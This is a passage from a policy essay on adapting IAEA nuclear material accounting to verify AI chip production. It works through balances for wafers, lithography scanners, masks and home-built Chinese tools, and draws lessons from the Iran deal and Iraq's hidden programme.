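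The list of sites would also have to change. Fabs make 28-nanometre chips with immersion scanners, which are lithography machines with water between the lens and the wafer. The same machines can print 7-nanometre chips with repeated exposures, so a plant that makes only older chips today could become relevant after some new equipment and a few years of practice. The agreement should specify who decides when to add a plant. The IAEA moved its starting point through internal policy papers, and the Stimson Center expected some member states to contest the latest paper.

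### A die's use depends on more than the die

Whether plutonium is usable in a bomb depends mainly on its isotopes, which a laboratory can measure. The IAEA treats almost all plutonium as usable. According to its glossary, a state may request an exemption for plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off too much heat to be practical in a weapon.

The agency also sorts nuclear material by strategic value, as DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* explains. It separates direct-use material, which can go into a bomb without further enrichment or time in a reactor, from indirect-use material. A chip agreement could borrow this distinction by treating finished accelerators as direct-use and loose dies as indirect-use, with longer time limits for the dies.

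Deciding which dies belong in the accounts would be harder. A die's usefulness for AI depends on its design, the memory beside it, the package that connects them and the software that runs on it. A company can change all of these except the design after the die leaves the fab. SMIC makes phone processors and AI accelerators on the same 7-nanometre-class line, so inspectors would have to account for the phone wafers too, if only to confirm what they were.

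Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with reactors. An operator can make plutonium in a declared reactor by secretly inserting extra uranium targets and removing them later. The IAEA calls this misuse, and it can happen without any change in the declared fuel. The equivalent in a fab is printing accelerators on wafers declared for phone chips. Inspectors of either facility have to check what it is doing as well as what it holds.

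Even a finished accelerator isn't a weapon. It can translate documents and, later the same day, train a forbidden model. Factory accounts could therefore establish how much computing power a state had, but not what it was for.

### Nothing for a swipe to find

At an enrichment plant, a swipe sample (particles wiped from a surface) can reveal what the plant has done. Silicon leaves no comparable trace because it is not radioactive, it makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight, and fabs continuously filter dust out of the air.

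A swipe could still have limited use. Chipmakers began putting hafnium in transistors with the 45-nanometre generation, so inspectors who found it in a plant that claimed to make only older chips would have reason to question that claim. But phone and AI chips from the same process contain the same materials in different patterns, and a chemical sample does not preserve the pattern.

The closest thing to a swipe sample is a finished chip. If inspectors obtained an accelerator that was missing from the accounts, they could take it apart, as TechInsights did with the Ascend 910B, to learn which process and perhaps which company had made it. This would be good evidence of cheating, but inspectors would have to find the chip first, and it would not show how many others there were.

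### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Some critics see these differences as a reason to drop the nuclear comparison altogether. An article in AI Frontiers argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, while nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy. It also argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can keep from everyone else. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel that works only because outsiders cannot easily get plutonium or enriched uranium on their own.

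Chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, but smugglers have already taken many of them to China. AI Frontiers expects a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States to dominate the chip supply chain only temporarily, and says better algorithms could reduce the need for advanced chips. It recommends building instead on standards organisations and agreements such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

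Brundage thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe. He points out that there is one TSMC and one ASML, but nine nuclear powers and perhaps soon ten. Comparing the number of sites to monitor is fairer than counting nuclear powers, and it supports his view even more. The IAEA visits 1,300 or more nuclear facilities and other locations, while fewer than 20 fabs make cutting-edge AI chips.

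Krawec objects that critics usually reject an "IAEA for AI" as a whole organisation, without looking at individual tools. Krawec assessed 24 IAEA tools separately and found that many depend on measuring nuclear material but several do not. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's system began with research reactors and later expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities, so a chip regime could also start small.

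The critics' argument about excludability is strong against any plan to stop China from obtaining AI chips, but much weaker against accounting for chips that China openly makes under an agreement. Japan has its own enrichment plant and has separated tonnes of plutonium, yet the IAEA still accounts for its material. Accounting can work even if a state is able to make the product, as long as it would struggle to make much of it in secret.

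The alternatives that AI Frontiers prefers would also serve a different purpose. A standards body could set rules for testing AI models or using them safely, but a limit on the number of chips would still require someone to count them. If governments never want such a limit, the critics are right that building an inspectorate for fabs would waste effort.

### The fab nobody declared

The most serious weakness of material accounting, in chip fabs as in nuclear facilities, is that it would not reveal an undeclared site, however accurate the material balance is.

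Iraq is the standard example. Before 1991 it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret weapons programme, including undeclared enrichment plants, that the accounts of the declared fuel had not revealed. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors did not visit.

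Baker writes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections. He also finds that the older inspection system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although these programmes all ended before producing a weapon.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swipe samples there. The protocol is voluntary, and China's version mainly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

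A chip agreement would need similar powers, which would help most if inspectors already had some idea where to look. A secret fab would need a steady supply of electricity, very pure water and specialised gases, as well as hundreds of machines and people who know how to run them. Analysts could look for signs of these in satellite images, company records and job advertisements. The IAEA keeps a database of public information about nuclear activities and updates it twice a day. Krawec rates an equivalent for AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission.

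Patel and colleagues used public information to link Huawei to a network of companies that make chips, equipment and materials, many of which were not on the US trade blacklist. They estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world, but they described their corporate family tree as incomplete. Huawei was hiding these fabs mainly from American export officials, who had no right to inspect them, so a state hiding a fab from treaty inspectors would probably take more care.

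### How the Iran deal counted centrifuges

The equipment inside a secret plant may be easier to track than the plant itself. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined equipment tracking with ordinary uranium accounting. It limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant for ten years. Iran had to put its surplus centrifuges in storage that the IAEA monitored continuously, and could take one out only to replace one that had failed.

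The deal also covered the hardest centrifuge parts to make. These are the rotor tube, which spins at very high speed, and the bellows, a flexible joint between sections of the tube. Iran had to give the IAEA a list of all its rotor tubes and bellows and report every change for 20 years. Inspectors could count and number them. Iran also had to declare the machines that shaped these parts, and the IAEA could monitor those machines.

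The result was an item balance like the one for wafers. In an invented month, Iran might start with 500 rotor tubes in store, make 120, install 100 and break 15:

500 in store + 120 made − 100 installed − 15 broken = 505 in store

As with scrapped wafers, inspectors would need to see the broken tubes.

Counting machines also sets an upper limit on how much a plant can produce. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges provided about 0.9 a year, so the 5,060 machines could supply about 4,600. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units, or about 13 months' work for those machines. This is close to the "breakout time" of around a year that Brundage gives for the deal. The deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, because a plant that starts with enriched material needs much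 less time.

This approach depends on unbroken monitoring. After the IAEA lost track of rotor production in 2022, any rotors Iran made could have gone to a plant that inspectors had never seen.

### Counting lithography machines

The immersion scanner is probably a fab's closest equivalent to a centrifuge. Other machines are just as necessary, but Chinese companies already make many of them. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take over much of the Chinese market for simpler etching tools, regardless of what other governments restrict. Immersion scanners are about the size of a bus, and ASML sold only about 130 of them worldwide in 2024. The company knows the serial number and original buyer of each one.

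The balance for a whole country would be:

scanners present = opening stock + imports + scanners built at home − exports − scanners destroyed

Because these are large numbered items, the unexplained difference should be zero. A single missing scanner would be serious because it could support 2,520 wafers a month, given the example fab's inputs (used in the next calculation). At that rate, it could print enough wafers for the hidden cluster in under two months, if the state also had the other equipment for a complete line.

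The accounts would have to track each machine rather than the company that bought it. Patel and colleagues point out that a supplier can deliver a tool to a warehouse, and the buyer can later move it to any fab. They conclude that export officials should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. A treaty inspectorate could go further and find each machine, read its serial number and repeat the check every year. The accounts should include second-hand machines, those in research laboratories and those in storage, which inspectors could seal.

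Spare parts provide another check. Patel and colleagues think that if the United States blocked all equipment with any American content, China's existing fabs would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. If they are right, fabs depend on a steady flow of foreign parts, and the suppliers' records would show roughly which machines were running. For example, orders for new parts for a scanner supposedly in storage would suggest that it was in use.

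### A ceiling on the fab's output

Suppose that four of the example fab's ten or so lithography machines are immersion scanners, and that they print the 40 most demanding of each wafer's 60 exposures. If each scanner can expose 200 wafers an hour and spends 70% of a 720-hour month doing so, the ceiling is:

4 scanners × 200 wafers an hour × 720 hours × 70% ÷ 40 exposures = 10,080 wafers a month

This ceiling is just above the fab's declared 10,000 starts, so there would be almost no room for undeclared wafers. But the ceiling is accurate only if its inputs are, and published figures suggest that some of them are too low.

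ASML advertises 275 wafers an hour for its NXT:1980Di, which it has sold to Chinese fabs, and 295 for the newer NXT:2050i. These speeds are for standard test conditions. Real production is slower when a layer needs more light or the fab changes masks often, so 200 wafers an hour is a plausible average but not a safe maximum. The 70% figure is also closer to an average than a maximum. Fabs generally expect mature scanners to be available more than 90% of the time, although some of that time goes on test runs and waiting for wafers.

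The number of exposures is the hardest input to check, because SMIC does not publish it. According to the trade magazine *Semiconductor Engineering*, a 7-nanometre process without extreme ultraviolet lithography has 80 to 85 mask layers. Older machines can print the less demanding layers, so 40 immersion exposures is a reasonable but uncertain estimate. The next table shows how much the ceiling depends on these choices.

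| Wafers an hour | Share of time exposing | Immersion exposures per wafer | Ceiling, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 40 | 10,080 |
| 275 | 70% | 40 | 13,860 |
| 200 | 90% | 40 | 12,960 |
| 275 | 90% | 40 | 17,820 |
| 200 | 70% | 30 | 13,440 |
| 200 | 70% | 60 | 6,720 |

A cautious inspector would assume the fastest plausible speed and the highest share of time, which gives 17,820 wafers a month. A fab that declared 10,000 could be hiding over 7,800, provided its other machines could keep up. At 45 good dies each, the hidden wafers would supply about 350,000 dies, more than the 200,000 that the hidden cluster needs.

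The ceiling is therefore too loose to replace a wafer count at a declared fab. Counters that record each machine's actual exposures would be far more precise. The ceiling is more useful when there are no such records, for example to calculate the most that a fab could have made while inspectors were away, or that a missing scanner could have made.

It also couldn't give the kind of warning the Iran deal did. At full speed, the example fab's four scanners could expose enough wafers for the hidden cluster in about 13 days, although finishing and packaging the chips would take months. To stretch the exposure time to a year, the agreement would have to limit the country to about a seventh of one scanner's capacity, which would end commercial production. Iran's civil programme could operate with few centrifuges, but a chip industry needs enough scanners to make far more than the forbidden quantity.

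### Counting masks

Accounting for scanners, like accounting for wafers, doesn't show what kind of chip a fab is making, because the same scanner can print phone chips or accelerators. Masks are the only production equipment specific to a design.

In the earlier case, the example fab declares 4,000 accelerator wafers a month but also secretly prints accelerators on 1,000 phone wafers. At 60 exposures per wafer, its accelerator masks should make 240,000 exposures but will make 300,000, even though total exposures have not changed. A counter that identified the mask as well as the wafer would reveal the switch.

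The operator could avoid this with a second, undeclared set of accelerator masks that carried the phone masks' identity codes. A mask is a quartz plate about 15 cm square that weighs about a third of a kilogram, so a set of 60 would weigh only about 20 kg and be easy to hide. Each mask can print thousands of wafers. One missing set could therefore print the chips for the entire hidden cluster, while one missing wafer would supply only 45 good dies.

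The accounts should begin at the mask shops. Leading shops draw the patterns with specialised electron-beam machines, most of which come from two suppliers, IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan. Inspectors could register these machines, as the Iran deal covered the machines for shaping rotor tubes. Each new mask would get a number and enter the accounts before it left the shop.

Mask shops already compare each new mask with the design data to find defects. Inspectors could observe that comparison and record a fingerprint of the pattern without keeping the design. At the fab, they would scan a random sample of masks from the lithography scanners and check their fingerprints against the record, which would catch a copied identity code. This would be more intrusive for the fab than counting wafers, because each mask contains a full layer of a customer's design.

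### Machines built in China

Accounting for scanners and mask-making machines relies heavily on records from foreign suppliers, which China is trying to replace. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that produced the required light but had not yet made working chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese fabs often set up a domestic tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic maker can learn from the foreign machine's results.

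Home-built scanners would add to the balance machines that no outside company had recorded. Suppose China declared 10 but had built 12. Even if the two hidden machines exposed only 100 wafers an hour and worked half the time, they could support 1,800 wafers a month, enough for the hidden cluster in about ten weeks. The output ceiling would also become less certain, because inspectors would have no published speed to use as a baseline and engineers could improve the machines every year.

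Inspectors would then have to monitor the factories that make the machines, as they did in Iran. They could count the parts that are hardest to produce, probably the projection lenses, the light sources and the stages that move the wafer. Each finished scanner would get a number before it left the factory. This would extend the agreement to another group of companies with secrets to protect, some of them closely tied to the Chinese state.

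The definition of a scanner would need regular review as well. An extreme ultraviolet machine can replace several immersion exposures with one, so it would count for more toward the ceiling. Canon already sells a machine that stamps patterns onto wafers instead of projecting them, and an agreement that listed only projection machines would not cover it.

Inspections would work much better if they began while China's lithography companies were still building a few machines a year, because inspectors could number almost every machine from the start. If they began after several years of unmonitored production, inspectors would have to work out from Chinese records alone how many scanners already existed. Miscounting by one scanner would matter more than miscounting by several thousand wafers.
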